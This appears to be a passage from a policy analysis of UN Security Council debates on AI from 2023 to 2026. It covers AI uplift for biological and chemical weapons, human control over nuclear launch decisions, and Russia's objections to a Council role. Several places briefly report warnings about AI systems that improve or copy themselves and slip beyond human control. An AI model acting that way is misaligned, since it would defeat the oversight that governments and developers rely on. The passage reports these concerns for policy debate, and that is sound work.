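The clearest challenge came from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, in December 2024. He told the Council there was no evidence that the AI of the time posed an existential risk or "a significantly increased threat over traditional technologies such as search engines and textbooks".

LeCun did not mention biological or chemical weapons, but his comparison is the right one for judging how AI affects the risk from them. Dangerous information was available in libraries and on the internet long before chatbots. The relevant measure is how much further somebody gets with AI than without it, which researchers call "uplift". A model could answer every question about a pathogen correctly and still provide little uplift if the person could have found the answers elsewhere and the hard part was the laboratory work.

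LeCun, like Amodei, had a stake in the matter. Meta was giving away its Llama models for anyone to download and modify, and LeCun told the Council that people had downloaded them 650 million times. Once people have a model on their own computers, its maker can no longer monitor how they use it or switch it off. If such models gave real help with weapons, Meta's approach would be hard to defend. LeCun did say that models should be rigorously tested. He also expected AI to progress dramatically over the next decade, so his reassurance applied to the systems of 2024.

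LeCun told the Council in 2024 that the threat from AI was no greater than that from textbooks. Nine months later, in 2025, Bengio told it that the barriers to biological and chemical weapons could fall. Nobody asked either of them to respond to the other, and members had nothing to help them decide between the two views.

No member directly disputed Bengio's warning about weapons in 2025. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, came closest later in the same session, when he listed "so-called existential risk" among "ideological fixations" that he considered dangers to progress. That plausibly answers Bengio's statement that AI beyond anyone's control could put all of humanity at risk, but not his point about chemical and biological weapons, because an attack could kill thousands of people without threatening humanity's existence.

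Russia objected to discussing the effects of AI on non-proliferation and disarmament in the Council. Its representative called this "at the very least premature" and did not say whether those effects were real. Lammy came closest to supporting Bengio. He praised the international report that Bengio chaired and also warned about both biological and chemical weapons.

### Proposals for a ban

Amodei made the most specific proposal at the 2026 meeting. He asked governments to begin with agreements so narrow that every country could support them, and gave a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons as an example. He also wanted evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess for themselves what frontier models can do.

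There is a good case for starting with biological weapons. The states that joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, including all five permanent members of the Council, have already given up these weapons, so they would lose little by promising not to use AI to make them. Talks on a subject where they already agree might also give the five practice in working together before they turn to more contentious uses of AI.

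The main objection to a ban on using AI to make biological weapons is that states are already forbidden to make them by any method, so a further promise would add very little. The bioterrorists in Amodei's example would not sign the agreement. A ban would make a practical difference only if it required governments to control what people and companies within their reach can do, for instance by requiring tests before a model is released.

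Amodei's second proposal, on evaluation and verification, probably matters more than the ban, but it is much harder to carry out. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and Guterres's remark that AI tools leave little trace suggests that checking for the misuse of models would be no easier. His example also omits chemical weapons, which Bengio had mentioned together with biological ones the year before.

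Two states outside the Council had made related suggestions in September 2025. Morocco proposed that the Council consider treating AI capabilities that terrorists might obtain in a similar way to how resolution 1540 treats mass-casualty weapons. Guatemala wanted the Council to consider "red lines" for AI development. Its examples were systems that repeatedly improve themselves, systems that copy themselves without human help, and "assistance in creating weapons of mass destruction". The day before Guatemala's suggestion, Bengio had told the Council that he and about 200 others, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, supported a call for international red lines. Guatemala may have had that call in mind.

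These proposals would place obligations on different people. Guatemala's would limit what developers may build. Morocco's would require governments to keep certain tools away from terrorists, which would mean deciding which tools are dangerous enough to control. Amodei's ban, at least as he presented it to the Council, would forbid a particular use, so it would mainly restrict people who misuse AI rather than the companies that sell it.

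Bengio called for licensing of frontier AI, which would normally require a developer to get official permission before building or releasing a powerful model. He also wanted international agreements to promote technical methods of making AI safe by design. If a licence depended on testing whether a model could help someone develop weapons, it could address some risks that a ban on misuse would not.

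In the remarks that 尚 and 谭 report, no permanent member addressed Amodei's ban. Kratsios said that the rapid development of frontier AI could not be a reason to pause. This answered people who wanted slower development, including Amodei, but left open whether the United States would accept a narrow agreement on biological weapons. France's foreign minister called for common rules within the UN. Britain's foreign secretary asked for safe AI, openness from the companies and better protection against accidents. A ban would be compatible with either position, but neither minister endorsed one.

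### How well the evidence supports the warnings

None of the members that warned about these weapons gave a source. Brazil referred only to "the news", but its phrase "new poisonous chemical compounds in a matter of hours" closely matches a finding in a well-known paper, and probably came from that paper or press coverage of it. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2022) reported that software for finding new medicines had proposed about 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in less than six hours, some of them known chemical warfare agents and others new.

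The study shows less than Brazil's wording suggests. The software produced designs, and the researchers neither made nor tested any of the new molecules. Their toxicity was only predicted, and many of the predictions may be wrong. Anyone who wanted a weapon would still have to obtain the ingredients (some of which governments control), make the substance safely and find a way to spread it. The paper did not cover pathogens, so Brazil must have based that part of its warning on something else.

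*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a trial published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, addressed the comparison LeCun had drawn. It randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory, either with access to AI models or with the internet alone. About 5 percent of those with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

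The people with AI did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, so the models may have helped somewhat. So few people in either group finished the whole set that a trial of this size could easily have missed a modest effect, but the result is evidence against a large one. The models dated from about the same time as those available when Lammy spoke of superhuman expertise in every smartphone, and that expertise was not enough for these novices to get the work done.

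The trial tested only beginners. A trained biologist who already has the practical skill might gain more from a model that fills gaps in their knowledge, or might gain less because they need less help. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and AI has improved a great deal since then, so the result cannot show what a novice could do with a model from late 2026.

For the newer models, much of the public evidence comes from system cards, in which developers describe a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with existing weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), the company treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that a more recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. In *Fable and Mythos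 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

Anthropic's view of Opus 5.5 does not necessarily conflict with the trial. About a year of progress separates the models, and a company can learn a lot about what its model knows without learning whether a beginner could act on the answers. A cautious company will also apply stricter safeguards before it is certain it needs them, so its decision to treat a model as having reached a threshold partly reflects how much risk it will accept.

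This evidence supports the warnings about access to expertise more strongly than those about new weapons. Lammy's "ultra novel" weapons and the "new types" in Korea's concept note correspond to the higher threshold, which Anthropic believes its latest model has not crossed. France's argument about dual-use expertise and Bengio's about lower barriers correspond to the lower threshold. But the trial suggests that access to expertise alone does not make a novice competent in a laboratory.

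Amodei told the Council that Anthropic tests every model for dangerous capabilities in areas such as biology and publishes its risk reports. That is an advance on 2023, when Clark said there were not even best practices for such tests. But a government that reads the reports still relies on the company's account of its own product, so the company keeps the information advantage that Clark had warned the Council about.

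## What speakers said about nuclear weapons

Most of what speakers have told the Council about AI and nuclear weapons concerns the principle that a person, never a machine, must decide whether to use them. Secretary-General António Guterres has repeatedly raised it since 2023. None of the five permanent members endorsed it in their speeches at the July 2023 or September 2025 meetings, although four had accepted it elsewhere by the second meeting.

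### Guterres's principle

In July 2023, according to the UN Security Council's verbatim record, Guterres urged governments to agree that nuclear weapons must always remain under "human agency and control". He added this to the recommendations in his New Agenda for Peace, a policy paper he was about to publish. The paper called for a binding treaty by 2026 against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. For nuclear weapons, he asked only for agreement on a "general principle". He probably judged that nuclear-armed states would accept a principle long before a treaty about their command systems.

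In December 2024 Guterres told the Council that nobody should leave the fate of humanity to the "black box" of an algorithm, and called the possible integration of AI with nuclear weapons alarming. In September 2025 he said that, until the world gets rid of nuclear weapons, any decision to use them "must rest with humans, not machines", according to the United Nations transcript.

Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General repeated that the decision to use nuclear weapons must rest with humans alone for as long as the weapons exist. He also called the potential integration of AI into nuclear command, control and communication systems "a recipe for catastrophe".

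These versions differ in scope. The 2023 wording, "agency and control" over nuclear weapons, could cover everything from the warning satellites to the missile crew. The 2025 wording covers only the decision to use a weapon. This narrower rule is easier to agree on and leaves more room for AI elsewhere. In 2026 Guterres kept the narrower rule but added a warning about the whole command system. He did not say whether governments should keep AI out of that system altogether.

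The later versions also begin with a condition, "until nuclear weapons are eliminated" or "as long as nuclear weapons exist". Many states without nuclear weapons want to abolish them and might object to a rule about using them properly. The condition lets these states support human control without accepting that anyone should have the weapons.

### Yi Zeng on the final decision

Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was the only outside expert to discuss nuclear use at the 2023 meeting, and neither of the two professors who briefed in 2025 discussed it. Zeng described his remarks as his personal view, so they do not commit the Chinese government.

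Zeng told the Council that a boy had asked him whether an AI-assisted nuclear bomb could save lives by destroying an asteroid heading for Earth. He thought the idea was risky and perhaps scientifically unsound, but better than letting AI help people attack one another with nuclear weapons. He concluded that humans must never give up responsibility for the "final decision-making" on nuclear use.

The word "final" allows a machine to take part earlier in the decision, but other parts of Zeng's speech were stricter. He argued that current AI systems process information without really understanding it, and therefore "cannot be trusted as responsible agents to help humans make decisions". In nuclear command, that argument would count against using AI for advice as well as for launch decisions. He also said that human control over weapons that use AI must be "adequate, effective and responsible",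 and that a machine could undermine this control by, for example, overloading a person with information. No other speaker that day offered a way to test whether humans were really in control.

### Who endorsed the principle

The table separates states that linked nuclear weapons to the need for human control from those that raised some other risk of combining AI with nuclear weapons. It excludes general calls for human control over the use of force and warnings about weapons of mass destruction that do not name nuclear weapons. The figures for July 2023 and 24 September 2025 are complete, but the states listed for 25 and 26 September are a minimum. A dash means that the table gives no count, though speakers may still have raised the subject.

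| Meeting | Briefers who raised the subject | States that endorsed human control over nuclear use | States that raised other AI-nuclear risks | Permanent five endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023, 15 Council members | Guterres, Yi Zeng | None | Brazil, Ecuador | None |
| December 2024 | Guterres | – | – | – |
| 24 September 2025, 15 Council members | Guterres | Sierra Leone, in substance | Pakistan | None |
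| 24 September 2025, 11 other states | | None | None | |
| 25 and 26 September 2025, other states | | Guatemala | Brazil, Holy See, Nepal, Singapore | |
| 23 September 2026 | – | – | – | – |
| 24 November 2026 | Guterres | – | – | – |

Brazil and Ecuador were the only members to mention a link between AI and nuclear weapons in 2023. Ecuador shared Guterres's concern about the "alarming potential link" and said all weapons systems should answer to human decision, control and judgement. That logically includes nuclear weapons, but Ecuador was speaking about lethal autonomous weapons. Brazil went further than Guterres, saying governments should not allow even the possibility of linking nuclear weapons to AI, which would rule out software that only gives advice.

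Britain's foreign secretary, James Cleverly, came close to raising nuclear weapons when he warned that AI could "enhance or disrupt global strategic stability" and that it challenged assumptions about defence and deterrence. Diplomats normally use "strategic stability" for the balance between nuclear powers, but Cleverly did not mention nuclear weapons or who should control them. Japan, the only country ever attacked with nuclear weapons, spoke about autonomous weapons but not nuclear ones.

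Of the Council members in September 2025, Sierra Leone's position was closest to Guterres's. Its foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, listed generative AI embedded in "nuclear command and control" among the systems that threaten peace when people have too little agency in the process. He later called for states to retain human agency in all military uses of AI. The UN press summary for that day includes Guterres's nuclear remark but not Kabba's.

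France said that it "fully" agreed with Guterres that no one should transfer a decision of life or death to an autonomous weapon operating without human control. China wanted AI to remain under human control and opposed autonomous weapons that work without human intervention. Either statement could be extended to nuclear weapons, but Guterres had addressed nuclear use in a separate sentence of the speech, and neither government responded to that sentence.

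The next day Guatemala gave the clearest endorsement by any state. According to the United Nations transcript, its foreign minister said that as long as some states possess nuclear weapons, there must be significant human control over the weapons and their delivery systems. This was broader than Guterres's rule about the decision to use a weapon, because it also covered the missiles, aircraft and submarines that deliver one.

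The Holy See (2025), which takes part in UN debates as an observer, warned that adding AI to nuclear command and control would create "new unknown risks" beyond the "already fragile and morally troubling logic" of deterrence. It also said that technology replacing human judgement in matters of life and death crosses boundaries that nobody should ever breach. It did not explicitly state the principle on nuclear use, but it very likely agrees with it.

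Many speakers used nuclear weapons as a comparison. Ghana recalled in 2023 how atomic weapons had led rival states to seek weapons of their own. In 2025 Greece wanted new institutions for AI like those created for nuclear energy and arms control, and Yoshua Bengio said that agreements on AI would need verification technology, "just like we did for nuclear". In these remarks, the speakers treated nuclear weapons as a precedent for governing AI and made no claim about what AI might do inside a nuclear command system, so a search of the records for the word "nuclear" would overcount the speakers who addressed that subject.

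A similar distinction applies to the September 2026 briefing. Reuters reported that it took place amid warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves and "slip beyond human control". This refers to developers losing control of their own systems, which could happen without any connection to nuclear weapons. A government could also let a simple program make a nuclear launch decision, even if that program was never in danger of escaping control. Support for human control in one sense is therefore not evidence of support for it in the other.

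### Why the principle is hard to apply

Under Guterres's rule, a person gives the order, but software may already have influenced what that person knows, which options they can choose from and how long they have to think.

In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report false, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more missiles. If an AI system had filtered the warning by combining data from several sensors, a person would still have been in charge. The system might have rejected the false alarm sooner, or it might have turned the same mistaken signal into a high-confidence assessment and given Petrov less reason to doubt it.

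Brazil, speaking as a state outside the Council, raised this problem on 26 September 2025, the last day of that debate. Its representative said that the lives of millions "could be at the mercy of a software error" and mentioned flaws in AI affecting "nuclear early warning systems" and "launch authority", according to the second United Nations transcript of the resumed debate. This was much more specific than Brazil's 2023 objection to any link between AI and nuclear weapons, because it identified two places where a fault could matter. Human control over the final decision directly addresses launch authority, but it helps with a false warning only if someone has the time and the means to check the warning.

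AI could also recommend a response. People under pressure often accept a machine's recommendation too readily, especially if it has usually been right before. A leader who sees only a program's highest-ranked options may never learn what it left out. Zeng's requirement that control be "adequate" and "effective" applies to this problem, but to meet it, a government would have to decide how much independent information an officer needs and how often officers should be expected to overrule the machine.

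Pakistan's main concern was that AI "compresses decision time", as its defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, put it in 2025, and so narrows the chance for diplomacy and de-escalation. He said that in Pakistan's conflict with India earlier that year, one nuclear-armed state used autonomous loitering munitions and fast "dual-capable" cruise missiles against another for the first time. Loitering munitions circle over an area before striking. Dual-capable missiles can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and the country under attack may not know which until the missile lands.

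Asif's example supports his point about time better than his point about AI, because a fast missile with an uncertain warhead would be dangerous even if nobody had used AI to aim it. He was also speaking for one side in the conflict. Still, AI could make the problem worse if each side adopted faster systems because it feared the other already had them.

The United States described greater speed as an advantage. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the White House after Asif, said that AI would bring "better, faster decision making" and greater awareness of events to "war fighters and statesmen alike". He did not mention nuclear decisions, but he said that improper use of AI could erode deterrence. Both positions can be right. If AI interprets the data faster, a leader has more time to think, provided that nobody then demands a decision sooner.

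In nuclear deterrence, each side refrains from attacking because it fears the other will retaliate. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said on 25 September that this assumes a human opponent with inhibitions and an instinctive value for life. If a state handed the strategic part of deterrence and diplomacy to AI, its rivals could no longer rely on that assumption. This gives governments a reason to care about human control of other countries' arsenals as well as their own, but each would have to trust the others' assurances that humans were in control.

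El Salvador gave more practical detail than most speakers, though it was discussing weapons command systems in general. It warned that AI could speed up responses and dangerously reduce the room for manoeuvre, and that poor or manipulated data could make a system unreliable. Data is a particular problem for nuclear warning systems because no country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack. Developers would have to train and test a system on simulations and false alarms, and good results in those tests might not carry over to a real crisis.

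In 2023, Brazil seemed to want AI kept out of nuclear command entirely. One argument against such a ban is that older warning systems have produced dangerous false alarms without AI, and better analysis using AI might catch some of them. But a ban would be a clearer rule, because governments would not have to decide how much AI can influence a decision before it no longer counts as human.

### What the permanent members have said elsewhere

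Three permanent members, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, had already accepted the principle outside the Council, in a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to some of the work that comes before the decision. The promise does not specify which actions are critical, or how much of an action a person must perform.

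The United States repeated the commitment in its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, an official statement of nuclear policy. In a defence policy published that June, Britain had promised to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control at all times, however it used AI in its strategic systems.

The first version of the American declaration on military AI, launched in February 2023, asked other states to adopt the three governments' rule on human control over nuclear weapons. In July the American representative, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, encouraged all UN members to endorse the declaration. He told the Council that it required military AI to be accountable to "a human chain of command", but he did not mention the nuclear clause. The United States removed the clause from the version it opened for endorsement that November, so endorsing the declaration did not commit states to human control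 over nuclear use. The United States did not change its policy on its own weapons.

In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly invited China and Russia to make the same commitment as the three Western powers. China did so on 16 November, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and, according to the White House, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also said that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

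This was the first time the two presidents had agreed on the point, and it brought in China, the one nuclear power whose AI industry rivals America's. But it was a statement of shared policy, not a treaty, and it did not define human control or provide a way to check that either side was complying. It also applied only to "the decision to use" the weapons, whereas the Western paper of 2022 included "informing" that decision. The Lima wording would allow AI to analyse warnings or recommend targets, as long as a person gave the order.

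Biden left office two months later, but the US defence authorisation act of December 2024 also supports the policy. It states that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

Russia was then the only permanent member that had made no comparable public commitment. In January 2022 it had joined the other four in declaring that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence that Zeng quoted to the Council. That joint statement does not mention AI or who decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Russia told the Council in 2023 that no AI system should call into question the "moral and intellectual autonomy of human beings", and in 2025 that AI must never dominate humans. Both statements are too general to show what Russia would allow AI to do in nuclear command. In 2025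 Russia also objected to the Council discussing how AI affects disarmament.

Russia's silence does not show that it would let a machine start a nuclear war. The Soviet Union built a system known as Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. By most accounts, once someone had activated the system, officers in a protected bunker would receive the authority to launch if sensors detected signs of a nuclear strike and contact with the leadership was lost. A person would still take the final step, but machines would largely have determined what that person believed. Russia could probably endorse Guterres's 2025 wording without giving up such a system.

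It is less clear why the four governments that had accepted the principle did not say so in the September 2025 debate. Each had only a few minutes to speak, and Korea had not asked about nuclear command in its concept note. They may also prefer to discuss their arsenals with one another, in wording they control. Delegates who followed only that debate would not have learned that China and the United States had agreed on the principle ten months earlier.

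### AI and the acquisition of nuclear weapons

No speaker in July 2023 or on 24 September 2025 specifically warned that AI could help someone acquire a nuclear weapon. The closest remarks were general ones about weapons of mass destruction, such as Cleverly's in 2023 and Guatemala's in 2025. On 26 September El Salvador added weapons of mass destruction and "the risk of proliferation" to a list of highly sensitive areas, but did not say which weapons it meant or how AI would help spread them.

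The most likely explanation is that information is not the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either normally takes large facilities, special equipment and years of work. Governments and international inspectors watch for signs of this work. An AI model cannot supply the material. It might help a government solve engineering problems or hide its purchases, but a small group seems less likely to build a bomb with a chatbot's help than to make a pathogen.

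### Nuclear and biological warnings compared

Speakers had a clearer rule for nuclear weapons than for biological ones, but they explained less about how the nuclear danger would arise. Guterres's principle can be stated in one sentence, and he repeated it with only small changes. There was no comparable rule for biological weapons until Dario Amodei proposed a ban in 2026. By then, several speakers had said they feared the spread of scarce biological expertise, a mechanism researchers can test at least in part.

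Claims about nuclear command are much harder to test because the systems are secret and governments have strong reasons not to reveal where they use AI or how often it is wrong. None of the speakers who raised the subject in July 2023 or September 2025 gave an example of AI already in use in a nuclear command system. The Holy See referred to the "rapid integration" of AI into nuclear weapon systems but offered no evidence in its statement. Brazil's early-warning scenario and Singapore's argument about deterrence are plausible without such evidence, but they do not show how likely a failure is.

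Amodei's proposals dealt with the use and testing of AI models, whereas Pakistan's most specific nuclear proposal was for "strategic communication on AI-nuclear intersections" between governments to reduce the risk of miscalculation. Asif did not say what this would involve, but nuclear-armed rivals could, for example, tell each other which decisions they would never automate, or use an existing hotline to check a suspicious warning. India and Pakistan could do either without waiting for the permanent members to agree on a general rule.

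## Russia's case against a Council role, and the states that preferred the General Assembly

Russia has argued since the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, that the Council is the wrong place to deal with the subject. Brazil and Ghana also had doubts at that meeting, but for a different reason. They thought all UN members should shape the rules for AI, which made the General Assembly a better forum. Russia has since emphasized that argument much more.

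### Russia's argument in July 2023

Russia's representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, objected to the meeting in his speech, but Russia did not try to stop it. According to the UN Security Council's verbatim record, the Council adopted the agenda without a vote. Russia could have asked for one, but it has no veto over procedure and would probably have lost. Polyanskiy spoke last of the fifteen members, so nobody answered him, though several had already argued the opposite.

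Polyanskiy began by saying that AI was at an early stage and that the unknowns were "far more numerous than the knowns". He said the choice of the Council as the forum was therefore "not obvious" to Russia.

Malta and Switzerland had drawn the opposite conclusion. Malta said the Council had an "important anticipatory role" and a responsibility to follow developments closely so that it could address threats in time. Switzerland also spoke of a responsibility to monitor AI "proactively". Russia's point about uncertainty is a weak argument against monitoring, because the Council does not need to know that something is a threat before monitoring it. It is a better argument against binding rules, but no member had proposed that the Council adopt any.

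Polyanskiy then said that Britain's concept note contained no concrete arguments for an "organic" connection between AI and peace and security, and only listed technological trends that could apply to any field. After reading out his chatbot's answer, he concluded that the connection was "somewhat artificial" and that AI agreed with him. He may have been joking, because the answer began with the statement that AI "can pose certain threats to international peace and security".

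A more serious problem with Russia's case is that Polyanskiy's speech did not address the misuse of AI for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Britain's concept note had mentioned bioweapons and weapons of mass destruction. The Council has dealt with these for decades, so they had the clearest link to its work of any item on Britain's list. Albania, which spoke just before Russia, had included biological weapons among the misuses that could directly affect international peace and security. It said that the need for standards of state behaviour and for risk assessment "provides a role for the Security Council".

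Russia wanted governments to start by working out what the risks were, how large they were and how to respond. Polyanskiy said that this required a professional discussion based on scientific expertise, which would probably take years. He added that the discussion had already begun elsewhere and that duplicating it would be "counterproductive". He named two forums:

- A group of governmental experts was discussing lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon.
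- A General Assembly working group, open to all UN members, was discussing the security of information and communications technology, including cyberattacks.

Neither forum dealt mainly with mass-casualty weapons. Polyanskiy did not mention the meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention's member states or the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical plants, though both would have been a closer fit.

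Two other speakers that day also wanted expert study, but saw it as a step towards action. Yi Zeng suggested that the Council set up its own working group on AI, because specialists would find it easier to agree on scientific and technical questions. Mozambique said that governments should negotiate a treaty if credible evidence emerged that AI posed an existential risk. Polyanskiy did not say what evidence would change Russia's position.

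Finally, Polyanskiy said that Russia opposed "supranational oversight bodies for AI". Secretary-General António Guterres had just welcomed calls for a new UN body inspired partly by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Polyanskiy also rejected attempts by one country to apply its rules to people or companies in another. He said that governments should lead on regulation and that companies should obey the law wherever they operate. His example, a Russian code of ethics, fitted this argument poorly because the country's large technology companies had developed it and it was not legally binding.

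This objection is about how much authority any international body should have over AI. It is not a reason to oppose a Council discussion, which does not appoint inspectors or impose obligations on anyone.

Polyanskiy also used much of his speech to attack Western governments and companies. He accused American intelligence services of interfering with technology companies, and said the main source of danger was AI's "unscrupulous champions" in the "so-called advanced democracies", not AI itself. He complained that a few companies and countries were taking most of the wealth from digital technology. By 2025, this distrust of the West had become central to Russia's case against a Council role.

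### How the argument changed

Polyanskiy spoke for Russia again in September 2025, as TASS's *Russia’s permanent mission to UN warns of existential risks for humanity* records. He called AI "a crucial element of national security for any state", according to the United Nations transcript, and no longer described its link to security as artificial. He also warned that a race between rival powers to develop AI could, like the arms race, put humanity's future at risk.

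Even so, Polyanskiy said it was difficult to see how the "generic topic" of AI fitted the Council's mandate to maintain peace and security. This is hard to reconcile with his own warning, since an arms race that endangered humanity would surely fall within that mandate. Perhaps, as the word "generic" suggests, Russia objected only to meetings on AI in general and might accept that the Council should deal with a particular conflict or attack in which someone had used AI. He did not make that distinction himself.

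Guyana's foreign minister, Hugh Todd, gave a more specific example of the connection in the same debate. He said that parties had used AI to evade the Council's sanctions and that the Council could use AI to detect this. He did not name a case, but if he was right, AI already affects the Council's ability to enforce its decisions, and no other UN body is responsible for those decisions.

In 2025 Russia also objected to the Council's membership. Polyanskiy said the Council had a "clear and unnatural overrepresentation of Western states", which might use it to impose a "narrow self-serving approach" and protect their technological lead.

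He was right about the numbers. Six of the Council's fifteen members at the time (40 percent) belonged to NATO, the Western military alliance, compared with 32 of the UN's 193 members (about 17 percent). But Western members could not have imposed rules on Russia through the Council, because six votes cannot pass a resolution and Russia has a veto.

They can still decide what the Council discusses. Britain, the United States and South Korea, an American ally, had convened all three formal meetings on AI up to that point, and so chose the themes and experts. Russia's veto does not protect it from this kind of influence.

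Polyanskiy extended the complaint to the international AI summits at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025. He said that the organisers had left out most developing countries, and asked who would decide what counted as "responsible" use of AI. He feared that a few governments would agree on standards at such summits and then have the Council endorse them. He had some reason for concern, because Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, speaking as a guest later in the session, said that the Council could lead in developing rules for AI in armed conflict and enforce limits on its use against people.

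Although Russia objected to a Council role, Polyanskiy thought the UN as a whole should coordinate work on AI, and he asked members not to "project" Russia's view of the Council onto the organisation. He also welcomed two new bodies that the General Assembly had created. Russia was more open to a UN role in AI than the United States, which rejected centralised international control of AI in the same debate.

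He described Russia's position as "unchanged", a description that covers both the British briefing and the American one of December 2024. Russia's conclusion was the same, but its reasons had shifted from doubts about whether AI was a security problem to doubts about who should handle it.

In September 2026 Alexander Lepkin, a Russian deputy ambassador, again accepted that AI carried risks and told the Council that reducing them depended above all on human control over what AI does. 尚 and 谭 report that he said states should set the controls nationally, and that international dialogue should be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus.

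The last word would keep companies out of any negotiation. It was probably aimed at the heads of three AI companies, who had briefed the same meeting. "Consensual" matters even more, because requiring consensus would let Russia block an agreement, as its veto lets it do in the Council.

Russia also repeated its complaint about the West. The day after the meeting, the Russian legal news agency RAPSI published a statement from Russia's mission under the headline *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026), roughly "The West has taken a self-serving approach to AI at the expense of inclusiveness". The mission saw a high risk that the Western group in the Council would try to impose its approach on everyone else, to the detriment of inclusive specialised forums. Polyanskiy had said almost the same a year earlier.

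The change in emphasis makes Russia harder to persuade. Better evidence could resolve its 2023 objection that too little was known, but not its complaint about the Council's membership, because changing the number of seats or the permanent members would require amending the UN Charter.

### Brazil, Ghana and the case for the Assembly

In 2023, Brazil's representative objected that AI, unlike other inventions with security implications, had developed mostly as a civilian technology. He said its largest effects on society would probably come from peaceful uses, so it would be premature to see it mainly as a matter of peace and security. He warned against concentrating discussion in the Council, which he said should not "overly securitize the topic". Securitising a subject means treating it mainly as a security threat, which can push other concerns, such as access to medicine or education, into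 the background.

Brazil therefore considered the Assembly the best forum for a "structured, long-term discussion". As evidence that such a discussion could work, it cited the Assembly's working group on information technology, which had gradually built common understandings among all UN members despite geopolitical tensions. Russia also cited this group.

Brazil also gave the meeting's sternest warning about AI and mass-casualty weapons, covering chemical, biological and nuclear weapons in one passage. This was consistent with its view of the Council's role. Brazil said the Council should stay vigilant and be ready to respond to incidents involving AI, and that the international effort should include the Council without being limited to it. Brazil was concerned that a body responsible for war and peace would come to dominate a subject that also affects schools and hospitals. A Council discussion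 restricted to these weapons would largely avoid that problem.

Ghana wanted states to develop principles for AI, but said that the process "should not be the preserve of the Security Council", because the other UN members had an equal stake in the outcome. It also argued that the technology would be difficult to limit without global consensus. States are less likely to enforce rules they had no part in writing, and a developer or terrorist could move to a country that ignored the rules.

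The Stimson Center, an American research institute, made a related criticism after the 2025 debate, noting that the Council's permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945 and that AI develops faster than diplomats can agree. The first point supports Ghana's argument, but the second applies at least as much to the Assembly, where many more governments have to negotiate.

Most supporters of a Council role thought the Council and the General Assembly could both work on AI. In 2023 Switzerland said the Council should be guided by the Assembly's work on the legal framework for AI. In 2025 France, speaking directly after Russia, said the Council had a "specific role to play", provided that it added something on matters within its mandate and acted consistently with other UN work. Sierra Leone said the Council complemented the wider UN effort. Guyana called the Assembly's two new AI bodies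 "good entry points" for the Council.

Slovenia went further than these states. Its president, Nataša Pirc Musar, said that the effect of AI on peace and security "requires action by the Security Council", and asked for regular briefings from the secretary-general on AI developments that affected security. China also called the Council's role "indispensable", so Russia was the only permanent member in that debate to argue that AI did not fit the Council's mandate.

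### What the Assembly has set up

When Brazil and Ghana spoke in 2023, the Assembly had very little in place on AI. It has since created several processes, so the case for using the Assembly is now stronger.

| Process | Subject | Relevance to mass-casualty weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 79/239 of December 2024, followed by a report from the secretary-general in 2025 | Military uses of AI, with a focus on those other than lethal autonomous weapons | Could cover AI in nuclear command |
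| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, created in August 2025 | Scientific evidence on the benefits and risks of AI outside the military domain | Could assess whether civilian AI helps terrorists to acquire weapons |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance, created in August 2025 | Yearly discussion of AI policy outside the military domain, open to all UN members | Could discuss rules for civilian models with dangerous capabilities |
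| Global mechanism on information technology, successor to the working group | Security of digital systems, including attacks that use AI | Mostly indirect |

South Korea and the Netherlands proposed the resolution on military AI. In his report, Guterres recommended that governments start a "dedicated and inclusive process" on the subject, and he repeated the recommendation to the Council in September 2025. By then, the Assembly had begun to study military AI but had not created a permanent forum for it.

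The 40-member scientific panel comes closest to the expert study that Russia called for in 2023. According to Xinhua, its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, asked the Council in September 2026 for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. His appearance shows how the Assembly and the Council might divide the work, with the Assembly's experts assessing the evidence and the Council hearing from them when their findings bear on security.

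Russia has not supported every AI process in the General Assembly, the universal body it says it prefers. Russia and North Korea were the only states to vote against resolution 79/239. Russia may have objected to the text, or to its links with the Seoul summit on military AI, which Polyanskiy later criticised.

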